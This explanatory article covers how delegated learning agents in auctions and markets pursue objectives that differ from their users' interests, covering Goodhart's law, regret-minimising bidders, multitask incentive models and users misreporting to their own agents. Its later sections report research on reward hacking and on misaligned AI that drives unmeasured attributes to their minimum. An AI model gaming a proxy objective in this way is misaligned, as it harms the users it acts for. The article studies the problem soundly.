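# When a learning agent's objective differs from its user's interests: how users, counterparts and suppliers game delegated agents in markets

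## What is delegated to a learning agent, and where can its goal come apart from the user's?

Learning agents are programs that bid, trade, shop or negotiate for a person or firm and adjust their behavior based on the results. Economists have long studied what goes wrong when one party acts for another (the principal-agent problem) and how to design markets in which people have reason to reveal what they know (mechanism design). Both theories bear on software delegates, but an ordinary bidding program, unlike a human employee, has no private interests. It pursues whatever objective someone typed in or built in. Problems arise when that objective differs from what the user wants, especially when somebody can profit from the difference.

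An online shoe shop that wants to advertise beside search results might enter in a web form that a click is worth 1 dollar. Software then bids for the shop thousands of times a day, once for each relevant search. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) treats this arrangement as typical. In commercial products the advertiser often states a target instead of a value. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) describes products that maximise clicks within a daily budget, and others that maximise conversions (sales or sign-ups) while keeping the average cost of each below a stated figure. Google's *About Smart Bidding* describes software that sets a bid in each auction, using signals such as the searcher's device, location and time of day. More than 80% of Google's advertisers used automated bidding in spring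 2021, according to company data in Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*.

Three things are easy to run together here. The shop wants profit. It declares a number. The agent optimises a formula into which that number goes. Kolumbus and Nisan keep them apart by writing s for the user's true parameters and p for the declared ones. In each round t the agent tries to raise u(p, aₜ), where aₜ lists what all the agents did in that round. The user's actual benefit over T rounds is

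U = (1/T) Σₜ u(s, aₜ).

The true parameters s never enter the agent's calculation. The declaration p matters to the user only through the play it brings about.

The formula an agent maximises can also differ from the user's goal. Aggarwal and colleagues distinguish an agent that maximises utility, meaning value won minus payments, from one that maximises value alone, subject to a constraint on payments such as a budget or a minimum return on spending. Value maximisation is popular partly because advertisers find it hard to put a money figure on what they win. For a business that wants to "increase profit", Google recommends strategies that maximise conversion value, which is related to profit but not the same. So the goal a user declares can differ both from what the user wants and from what the software does.

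### Goodhart's law

The trouble with stand-in goals is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote a paper on British monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia lists it as containing the first reference to the law. Goodhart claimed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once the authorities rely on it "for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea from there through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*, contains the now familiar version: once people treat a measure as a target, it "ceases to be a good measure."

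Goodhart's law does not always hold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* reviews earlier formal work which found that whether it holds depends on how the tail of the goal's distribution compares with the tail of the measure's error, meaning the discrepancy between goal and measure. Roughly, if huge errors are more common than huge successes, optimizing hard for the measure mostly selects for errors.

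Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. The simplest is regressional. If the measure equals the goal plus random noise, then picking cases with a high measure also picks cases with high noise. This happens with any inexact measure. Suppose the true conversion rates of ad placements are normally distributed around 2% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. Placements predicted to convert at 4% will then convert, on average, at 3%. In the extremal variant, selection pushes a system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In the causal variant, the intervention itself breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, enough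 windmills built where a model predicts strong wind will slow the wind there.

The fourth variant is adversarial and requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (supposed) story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras. They also give a model without a bounty, in which the user's measure is the goal plus some extra factor X, and an adversary who knows this ties its own gain to X. Cases that score high on the measure tend to have a high X, so the adversary gains when the user selects them. For instance, a website that sells ad space to click-maximising bidders could put the ads where people are likely to tap them by accident.

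All four variants occur in markets, often together. The adversarial variant matters most for delegated agents, because nearly everyone who deals with such an agent can gain or lose money depending on how it responds. More data reduces prediction error, but it helps much less against someone who watches the measure and adapts their behavior to it.

### Who can game the agent

Kolumbus and Nisan show that users often gain by misreporting their parameters to their own agents, which turns the choice of what to declare into a game among the users (a "meta-game"). *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) examines the same issue in advertising products. Advertisers give constraints to auto-bidders, which reach an equilibrium across many auctions, and an advertiser might do better by stating a false budget or target. This fits awkwardly into the Goodhart scheme, because the person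 distorting the proxy is the one whose interests it stands for.

A counterpart can game an agent even when nobody, including the user, has misreported anything and the agent does what its designer intended. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller facing a buyer whose software learns from past payoffs. The seller gives the item away at first to draw the software into high bids, then charges steep prices near the end.

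The agent's supplier may also have interests that differ from the user's. Aggarwal and colleagues note that either the advertising platform or a third party may own the bidding system, and a platform that owns it collects the money its customers' agents spend. Kolumbus and Nisan expect competition to limit this problem, since another company should offer a better agent if the platform's agent favours the auctioneer. That is reasonable if advertisers can detect the bias, but they may not be able to, because search engines generally do not publish the formulas they use to set reserve prices (the minimum bids they accept), as Braverman and colleagues point out.

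Working out when any of these three succeeds takes some tools from auction theory, learning theory and game theory.

### First-price and second-price auctions

The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. If the bids are $10 and $6, the winner pays $10 under first-price rules and $6 under second-price rules.

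A bidder in a second-price auction can do no better than bid its true value v. If it wins, it pays the highest rival bid, r, so its own bid affects whether it wins but not the price. Winning is worth v − r, so the bidder wants to win exactly when v exceeds r, and bidding v achieves this whatever the rivals bid. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when no participant gains by misreporting. The second-price auction has this property in its strong form, because bidding truthfully is best against any rival bids, not only truthful ones.

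In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so it bids less. How much less depends on what its rivals will do. If two bidders value the item at $10 and $6 and know each other's values, the stable outcome is for the lower-value bidder to bid $6 and the other to bid $6.01. The price is then about the same as in a second-price auction.

Platforms that sell several ad slots on a page use generalised versions of both formats, in which higher bids win the slots that draw more clicks. Bidding well in these auctions is harder, and the formats also change. Aggarwal and colleagues report that Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019 and that Twitter did the same for mobile apps in 2020. An advertiser who cannot calculate the right bid has good reason to let software find it by trial and error.

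### Regret and the multiplicative-weights rule

The standard yardstick for such software is regret. Let uᵢ(a) be the payoff that action a would have earned in round i, and aᵢ the action the agent took. Over n rounds, regret per round is

Regret = (1/n) [ maxₐ Σᵢ uᵢ(a) − Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ) ].

If an agent earned 3 dollars over ten auctions, and a constant bid of 50 cents would have earned 5, its regret is 20 cents per auction. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the sequence of payoffs. The comparison holds rivals' bids fixed, which is an important limitation because rivals might have reacted if the agent had bid differently.

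A no-regret learning algorithm needs some randomness. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that an opponent can predict the next action of any deterministic rule, then assign that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. With two actions, the rule earns nothing, while playing one of them throughout would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds, so average regret per round is at least one half.

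Under the multiplicative-weights rule, which Hartline calls exponential weights, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. Every action starts with weight 1. When payoffs lie between 0 and h, an action whose past payoffs add up to U has weight (1+ε)^(U/h), where ε is the learning rate. With ε = 1 and payoffs of 0 or 1, a payoff of 1 doubles an action's weight. Here is a run with two bids, where the high bid earns 1 in the first two rounds and the low bid earns 1 in the last two.

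| Round | Weights (high, low) | Probabilities | Payoffs (high, low) | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 4/5, 1/5 | 0, 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 | 0.33 |

The agent expects 1.70 in total. Either bid, held throughout, would have earned 2, so the regret is 0.30, or 0.075 per round.

The general guarantee, for k actions, is that the expected total ALG satisfies

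ALG ≥ (1 − ε) OPT − (h/ε) ln k,

where OPT is the total of the best fixed action. The proof tracks the sum of all weights, which starts at k. Since (1+ε)^x ≤ 1 + εx for x between 0 and 1, a round in which the agent expects payoff g multiplies the sum by at most 1 + εg/h, which is at most exp(εg/h). The final sum is therefore at most k·exp(ε·ALG/h). It is also at least the weight of the best action alone, (1+ε)^(OPT/h). Taking logarithms and using ln(1+ε) ≥ ε − ε² gives the bound. Setting ε = √(ln k / n) balances the two losses and leaves regret per round of at most 2h√(ln k / n). For 100 possible bids this comes to about 4% of the maximum payoff after 10,000 auctions and 0.4% after a million, which a busy advertiser's agent can reach.

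The rule as stated requires knowing what every bid would have earned. An agent that observes only the payoff of its own bid can use EXP3, a variant that occasionally tries each bid and estimates the missing payoffs.

Multiplicative weights and EXP3 both belong to a family that Braverman and colleagues named mean-based. Over T rounds, a mean-based agent picks an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's running total is more than γT behind another's, for some γ that shrinks as T grows. With T = 10,000 and γ = 0.02, the agent chooses a bid that has fallen more than 200 behind with probability at most 2%. Old results count as much as new ones, so in round 3 of the table the agent still puts 80% on the high bid, which has just stopped paying. Swap regret is a stricter measure that evaluates each action over the rounds in which the agent chose it.

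Braverman and colleagues cite data from Microsoft's search engine Bing in which most bidders behaved as a no-regret learner would for some value per click.

### Equilibrium and commitment

When several such agents interact, each one's payoffs depend on what the others are learning. The classical prediction for a game is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' and any randomising is independent across players. The first-price outcome above, with bids of $6.00 and $6.01, is one example. Learning agents may not reach a Nash equilibrium, and their bids may cycle indefinitely.

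On average over time, the play of regret-minimizing agents approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play, possibly coordinated, in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example for a first-price auction between two bidders who both value the item at 1. The two always bid the same amount, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, each a quarter of the time. If a coin toss breaks ties, each bidder earns 0.271 on average. A bidder who switched to a constant bid just above 0 would earn 0.25, and one just above any of the other three levels would earn 0.27, so neither bidder would gain by switching to a constant bid. The seller collects 0.46 on average, compared with nearly 1 in the Nash equilibrium, where both bidders bid about 1.

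Coarse correlated equilibrium is linked to regret almost by definition. If all agents are advised to repeat what they did in the same randomly chosen past round, an agent would gain by playing one fixed action instead exactly when it has positive regret. As Hartline sets out, no agent has regret if and only if the empirical distribution of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a game may have many such equilibria, with very different prices, so the no-regret property alone does not determine who gets the money.

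Sometimes a player can do better by moving first and being unable to back out. Suppose a seller chooses whether to skimp or take care, and a buyer chooses the size of an order. The seller's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Seller skimps | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Seller takes care | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Skimping is better for the seller whatever the buyer does, so the buyer expects it and orders little, and the seller earns 1. If the seller could commit to taking care, it would get the large order and earn 2. If it could commit to skimping just under half the time, the large order would still be worthwhile for the buyer, and the seller would earn almost 2.5. The 2.5 limit is the seller's Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing first to a strategy to which the other best-responds. Against a no-regret agent, the seller can commit without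 a contract. Hartline observes that if a leader plays the same strategy in every round, the agent learns the best response to it.

### The revelation principle

The revelation principle seems to imply that users can safely tell their agents the truth. It states that for any mechanism, and any equilibrium of it, there is another mechanism in which participants just report their private information, truth-telling is an equilibrium, and the outcomes are the same. The proof builds the second mechanism from the first. Suppose two bidders have values drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and meet in a first-price auction, where in equilibrium each bids half their value. In the new mechanism, each bidder reports a value to the auctioneer, who enters half of it as the bid. A bidder who lies ends up bidding something other than half their true value, which was already unprofitable in the original auction.

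A bidding agent resembles this helpful auctioneer, except that it learns. The auctioneer applies a fixed rule for each bidder, so one bidder's lie leaves the others' bids unchanged. Learning agents bid according to what they have encountered so far. If a user declares a false value, the user's agent bids differently, and the rivals' agents learn from those bids and change their own later bids. The lie therefore changes the opponents' behaviour, which the proof held fixed, and whether lying benefits the user depends on the game the agents are playing.

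## How does a flawed objective hurt a user even when nobody is gaming it?

A user can lose money through an agent, even if no rival reacts to its bids and nobody reports anything false, simply because the agent's objective leaves out something the user cares about or gives it the wrong weight. Economists developed the theory of this for employees whose pay depends on a measure of their work. In a 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", Steven Kerr collected cases involving politicians, soldiers, doctors and factory workers, and blamed a fascination with simple, quantifiable standards and too much emphasis on the parts of a job that are easy to see. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, adds later cases. Sears, for instance, paid its car mechanics according to the profits on repairs, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary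 repairs.

The mechanics presumably knew that Sears didn't want this. But a bad measure also does damage when the agent acts in good faith, and the economic models show how much.

### Paying for one task out of several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend less time teaching creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

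Suppose that each extra hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of untested teaching. An hour of test preparation is worth 3 to the school and an hour of untested teaching is worth 4. The extra hour then brings a net gain of 3 − ½ × 4 = 1, so the best bonus for it is 1 and not 3. This holds even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula, for a measure without error, is

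bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more tested and untested work, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of untested work that a unit of tested work displaces. If a full hour were displaced in the example, the best bonus would be −1.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The builder will put in some hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how they are divided between the two. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, moves all of the builder's attention to punctuality, so the homeowner does best to offer no bonus. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion while commercial construction contracts often do, since commercial buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality.

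### How much a distorted measure costs

A later model by the economist George Baker gives the size of the loss. In Gibbons's simple version, the employee doesn't mind risk and divides effort among several activities, e = (e₁, e₂, …). A unit of effort on each activity adds f = (f₁, f₂, …) to what the employer values and g = (g₁, g₂, …) to the measure. Apart from random noise, the value is f·e, meaning f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + …, and the measure is g·e. Effort costs the employee ½|e|², or half the sum of the squared efforts. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus b for each unit of the measure.

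The employee maximises b(g·e) − ½|e|². One more unit of effort on activity i earns bgᵢ and costs eᵢ, so the employee stops at eᵢ = bgᵢ. In short,

e = bg.

The true values f have no influence on what the employee does. The surplus, meaning value minus the cost of effort, is

S(b) = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|².

The salary only determines how employer and employee share it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best bonus, b* = f·g/|g|², and a surplus of (f·g)²/(2|g|²). An employer who could dictate effort directly would choose e = f and get a surplus of ½|f|². Since f·g = |f||g| cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g,

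S(b*) = ½|f|² cos²θ.

So the best bonus recovers a fraction cos²θ of the possible surplus.

Suppose a salesperson's employer counts sign-ups. Recruiting adds 1 to value and 1 to the count. Looking after existing customers adds 1 to value and nothing to the count. Prize draws add nothing to value but 2 to the count, because they attract people who sign up and never buy. So f = (1, 1, 0) for value and g = (1, 0, 2) for the count.

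| | Effort (recruiting, service, prize draws) | Value | Effort cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer dictates effort | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bonus of 0.2 (the best) | 0.2, 0, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bonus of 0.4 | 0.4, 0, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bonus of 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

A bonus of 1 would be ideal if the count matched the value exactly. With this count, that bonus is far worse than none, because the salesperson works hard, mostly on prize draws, and the employer has to pay enough to make that work worthwhile for the salesperson. Counting in different units would change the best bonus but not the surplus, which depends only on the angle.

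Gibbons also uses the model to correct the common mistake of judging a measure by its correlation with the goal. A division's earnings and its firm's share price may rise and fall together because of the business cycle, even though paying managers for earnings leads them to neglect the long run. Similarly, an online shop's conversions and profits may both jump every December whatever its bidding agent does, so their correlation is no evidence that the extra conversions the agent buys are profitable.

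### What changes when the agent is software

Effort and risk don't burden a bidding program, so one classic reason for weak incentives doesn't apply to it: performance pay exposes cautious employees to bad luck. The distortion remains, because it arose in the example even though the salesperson was indifferent to risk.

Replacing the salesperson with a program removes the usual remedy of weakening the bonus, because multiplying the score it maximises by 0.2 doesn't change which action scores best. The user can limit the program's activity instead. Suppose its activity e now costs the user ½|e|² in money. If the program maximises sign-ups subject to |e| being at most R, it chooses e = Rg/|g|, the same mix of activities as before. A limit of R = 0.45 gives a surplus of 0.1, and a limit of 2.24 gives −1.5. A tight limit can therefore replace a weak bonus, though it doesn't improve the mix.

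An objective can also lead an agent to take more or less risk than the user wants. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) considers agents whose rewards stop when their resources run out. Such an agent ignores losses that fall on the user afterwards.

Software also lacks a human employee's sense of what the instructions left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare objectives for AI systems with contracts, which almost never cover every contingency. In their example, an employer pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could mean a bill, a bad reputation or at least embarrassment. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Similarly, a salesperson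 might well tell the employer that the prize draws attract no buyers, whereas a conventional program that maximises sign-ups would run more of them.

Once a program's objective differs from its user's, each can do well at the other's expense, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think it useful to analyse them as players in a game, even though a program has no private interests. They also suggest adapting the economist's advice to "sell the firm to the agent". An owner who collects all the profits has reason to care about everything that affects them. Designers could similarly reward a system for the wider returns of the business as well as for its narrow task. For the online shop, that might mean giving the agent data on profit margins, returned goods and repeat purchases.

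*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as mostly conceptual, which is fair, and treats choosing a reward as an optimisation problem for the principal. Under this framing, there is no reason to expect that the best objective to give an agent is the user's true one. In Baker's model, for example, the best bonus was 0.2 rather than 1.

### What happens to whatever the objective omits

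In Baker's model, the activity that doesn't count gets no effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show that an agent may also use up things the user already has. In their model, the user cares about several attributes of the world, the agent's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the agent could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one in the objective, and improve its score.

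Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Their squares may add up to no more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose that diversity and well-being start high and that none of the four can fall below zero.

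| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Agent's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent helps at first because it moves resources to attributes that were in short supply, but it keeps moving them after this stops helping. A user who watched only the score, or judged the system by a short trial, would think it was working well.

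Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the eventual loss has no limit, whichever attributes the designer picks. The conditions are, roughly, that moving too far in any direction leads to states that are impossible or bad, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns to every attribute typically make the first condition true. The second often fails for a bidding agent, because an advertiser with a daily budget of 200 dollars can't lose more than 200 dollars a day on ads. Such limits rule out the theorem's unbounded losses but still allow plenty of ordinary ones.

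The paper also proves that two remedies work in the model. One is to keep the agent from affecting the omitted attributes, which is hard if nobody has listed them. The other is to update the objective as circumstances change, so that it always covers the attributes that matter most relative to the resources they require. This works if the agent doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the user to keep up. In the example, the user would have to update the objective around the middle row.

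### How bad is it, and does it always get worse?

Some recent theory makes stronger claims. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI by replacing the cost of effort with a fixed budget of resources. They suppose that the evaluation drives a share λ of the agent's behaviour and that the user's real goals, which the agent has partly absorbed in training, drive the rest. For a quality that the user weights at w and the evaluation at r, they define a distortion index

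D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ),

which falls to 1 − λ if the evaluation omits that quality. They prove that, if the same effort yields the same improvement in every quality, the omitted ones get less effort than the user would want.

The theorem establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluation covers one of them with the right weight, and λ is one half. If each quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the covered quality and 20% into the other, and the user gets 95% of the best achievable value. As λ approaches 1, effort on the omitted quality falls toward zero and the user's share falls toward 71%. A λ near 1 is the natural assumption for a bidding program that has learned only its formula.

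Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without bound as agents gain more tools. Each interacting pair of tools adds a new way for things to go well or badly. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so evaluators with ordinary budgets cover a shrinking share. The counting is plausible, but the conclusion about harm is less secure because it assumes that distortion always rises as coverage falls, which isn't true in the model. If the evaluation covered nothing, all the weights would shrink by the same factor and the agent would divide its effort exactly as the user wished.

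An imperfect objective can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every option. The score still ranks the options correctly, so optimising it does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, as optimisation of the proxy intensifies, the true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, or has a single turning point, like the peak in the recommendation example.

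In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the extreme case of very capable agents that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, such agents cause catastrophes, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting an agent's capability by the right amount produces good results. They note that most of the reward hacking described in earlier work was benign.

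The alternative to a flawed agent is usually the user's own flawed judgement. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that delegating every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement on values, but that delegating a particular kind of decision can benefit the user despite considerable disagreement, if the agent is better informed or has better options. An advertiser who can't place bids in thousands of auctions a day may still benefit from an agent that can, even if its objective is visibly wrong. It still makes sense to ask whether a different instruction would do better.

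### Correcting an average-cost target

Suppose a conversion is worth 10 dollars to an advertiser. Ten conversions are available at 4 dollars each and another ten at 16 dollars each, and these prices don't depend on what the advertiser does. The agent maximises the number of conversions while keeping their average cost no higher than the target the advertiser declares. If the advertiser declares the true value, 10 dollars, the agent buys all twenty. They cost 40 + 160 = 200 dollars, an average of 10 each, and they are worth 200 dollars, so the profit is zero. Buying only the ten cheaper ones would have made a profit of 60 dollars.

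The agent has followed its instructions perfectly, but the target applies to the average cost, while profit depends on the cost of each additional conversion. Each cheap conversion costs 6 dollars less than the target, and the agent uses that slack to pay 6 dollars too much for an expensive one. Whenever the agent spends right up to a target equal to the true value, total cost equals total value, leaving no profit.

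The advertiser can fix this by declaring a lower target.

| Declared target | Conversions | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| 6 | 12 | 72 | 48 |
| 8 | 15 | 120 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0 |

With a target of 5, the agent stops at ten conversions, because one expensive conversion would raise the average cost to 56/11, or about 5.09. The right target is the average cost when the next conversion would cost more than it is worth. If costs instead rose steadily from zero, the average would always be half the cost of the latest conversion, so the advertiser should declare half the true value, which is again 5.

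The correction depends on knowing roughly what conversions cost, and advertisers hire bidding agents partly because they don't know. It also goes out of date when those costs change. If the cheap conversions rise to 6 dollars, an agent with a target of 5 buys nothing, and the advertiser misses a profit of 40 dollars. If they fall to 2 dollars, the agent can buy two of the expensive ones and still meet its target, which makes the profit 68 dollars instead of 80. An agent that maximised value minus payments would need only the value of a conversion, 10 dollars, to buy the cheap conversions and refuse the expensive ones in all of these cases.

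A user can therefore misreport to correct for a flaw in the agent's objective. Declaring 5 harms nobody in the example, which has no rivals to affect. In a real auction, the same declaration might also influence how competing agents bid, and an outsider who saw only the number could not tell which purpose it served. The two purposes can be distinguished when the agent's formula has the same form as the user's own payoff, because there is then no flaw to correct, and a user who still gains by misreporting must be gaining through the reactions of others.

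## Why would a user misinform their own agent?

A user can sometimes earn more by giving their agent false numbers, even when the agent's formula matches the user's payoff. The gain comes from changing how rivals' agents play, since they adapt to what this agent does. If their play stayed the same, a no-regret agent with the true numbers would leave the user little room to improve.

Kolumbus and Nisan work out when a user would misinform their own agent. In their meta-game, each user's only decision is what to declare to a fixed learning agent. The agents then play the same game against each other for many rounds, each observing all the agents' past actions. Kolumbus and Nisan call a meta-game *manipulation-free* if truth-telling by everyone is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user would gain by being the only one to lie.

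Analysing a meta-game requires knowing where the agents' play will end up. Kolumbus and Nisan pick games in which the average play of any no-regret agents approaches a single known equilibrium, whether the agents use multiplicative weights or another rule. They can then find the agents' average play by solving the game with the payoffs the users declared, and use the users' true payoffs to calculate what each user gains from that play.

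### Two firms that choose quantities

In Cournot competition, a standard model of rivalry between producers, each firm decides how much to make and the total determines the price. Suppose that two firms make quantities q₁ and q₂, that the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, and that each unit costs ½ to make. Firm 1's profit is

q₁ (1 − q₁ − q₂ − ½).

Each firm leaves the quantity to a learning agent and tells it the cost of a unit. If the firms declare costs x₁ and x₂, and both end up producing, the agents' average quantities approach

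q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3 and q₂ = (1 + x₁ − 2x₂)/3.

When the firms declare their costs honestly, each produces 1/6 of a unit, the price is 2/3, and each earns 1/36. Kolumbus and Nisan show that firm 1 earns more by declaring a cost of 3/8.

| Declared costs | Quantities | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (truth) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 = 0.028 | 1/36 = 0.028 |
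| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 = 0.031 | 1/64 = 0.016 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 = 0.020 | 1/50 = 0.020 |

The lie makes firm 1's agent produce too much. If firm 2's agent stayed at 1/6, firm 1's profit would fall to 1/48, or 0.021. But firm 2's agent finds that large quantities are no longer profitable and cuts back to 1/8, which supports the price and more than makes up for the loss.

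Regret is misleading here. With firm 2 making 1/8, firm 1 would have earned 0.035 by making 3/16 instead of 1/4. Anyone who measured the agent's regret using firm 1's true cost would conclude that the agent was performing badly and that firm 1 should correct its declaration. But if firm 1 did so, firm 2's agent would expand again, and both firms would go back to earning 0.028.

To find the best lie, put the agents' quantities into firm 1's true profit, which becomes

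(1/9)(1 + x₂ − 2x₁)(x₁ + x₂ − ½).

This is largest at x₁ = (2 − x₂)/4, which gives 3/8 when firm 2 is honest. Firm 2 has the same incentive. The only declaration that is a best reply to itself is 2/5, and when both firms declare it, both earn less than if both had been honest. As in a prisoner's dilemma, each firm gains by lying whether or not the other does.

Kolumbus and Nisan's Theorem 2 generalises this to any two firms with constant unit costs and a price that falls in a straight line as output rises. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, total output is at least as high as it would be if both firms were honest, and the price is no higher. If both firms stay in the market, neither earns more than it would under honesty, but if one drops out, the survivor earns at least as much as it would under honesty.

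As an example of the last case, suppose firm 1's unit cost is 0.3 and firm 2's is 0.6. With honest declarations, firm 1 produces 0.333 and earns 0.111, firm 2 produces 0.033 and earns 0.001, and the price is 0.633. In the meta-game, firm 1 declares 0.2. Its agent then produces 0.4, which pushes the price down to 0.6, exactly firm 2's cost. Firm 2's agent learns to produce nothing, and firm 1 earns 0.12. Firm 1 has to keep lying as long as firm 2 could come back. If firm 2 closed for good, firm 1 could declare its true cost and the price would rise to 0.65, higher than when both were honest.

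According to Theorem 3, the Cournot meta-game is manipulation-free only if at least one firm produces nothing under honest declarations or both firms have zero costs. The second exception exists because a firm with zero costs would like to declare a negative cost, but the model doesn't allow negative declarations.

### A game of opposed interests

In matching pennies, two players each pick a side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Kolumbus and Nisan change two of the payoffs. The row user's payoff comes first in each cell.

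| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Bottom | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise, each at frequencies that give the other the same average payoff from either action. Let p be the frequency of top and q the frequency of left. Top earns the row user 3q − 1 on average and bottom earns 1 − 2q, so the two are equal when q = 2/5. The same calculation for the column user gives p = 2/3. The row user then earns 1/5 on average and the column user 1/3.

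So the column agent's frequencies depend on the row user's payoffs, which lets the row user influence the column agent. Suppose the row user declares 1 instead of 2 for the top-left cell. The row agent at first plays top less often. The column agent then does better with left, which yields 3 against bottom, and plays it more until the row agent is again indifferent under the declared payoffs, at q = 1/2. The frequency of top returns to 2/3 on average, since it depends only on what the column user declared. The row user benefits from left being played more, and now earns 1/3 instead of 1/5. The column user still earns 1/3.

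The row user would gain more from a bolder lie. If they declare −½ for the same cell, left comes up four times in five and they earn 0.73. The column user could also lie, by declaring 1 instead of 3 for the bottom-left cell. If the row user is honest, this raises the column user's payoff from 1/3 to 2/5. If both declare 1, the row user earns 1/4 and the column user 1/2, so both are better off than if both were honest. But those declarations aren't stable, because each user would still gain by changing their own.

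In equilibrium, the row user declares 3 and the column user declares 1/3. The agents play top 2/5 of the time and left 1/3 of the time, and the users earn 1/5 and 1/3, exactly as if both had been honest. Rewriting the two true payoffs shows why:

row user's payoff = 1/5 + 5(p − 2/5)(q − 2/5),

column user's payoff = 1/3 − 6(p − 2/3)(q − 1/3).

The row user's declaration determines q, and the column user's determines p. If the row user is honest, q is 2/5 and the second bracket in the row user's payoff is zero. In the equilibrium of lies, p is 2/5 and the first bracket is zero. If p had any other value, the row user would want to raise or lower q. The row user therefore gets 1/5 in both cases. By the same reasoning, the column user gets 1/3.

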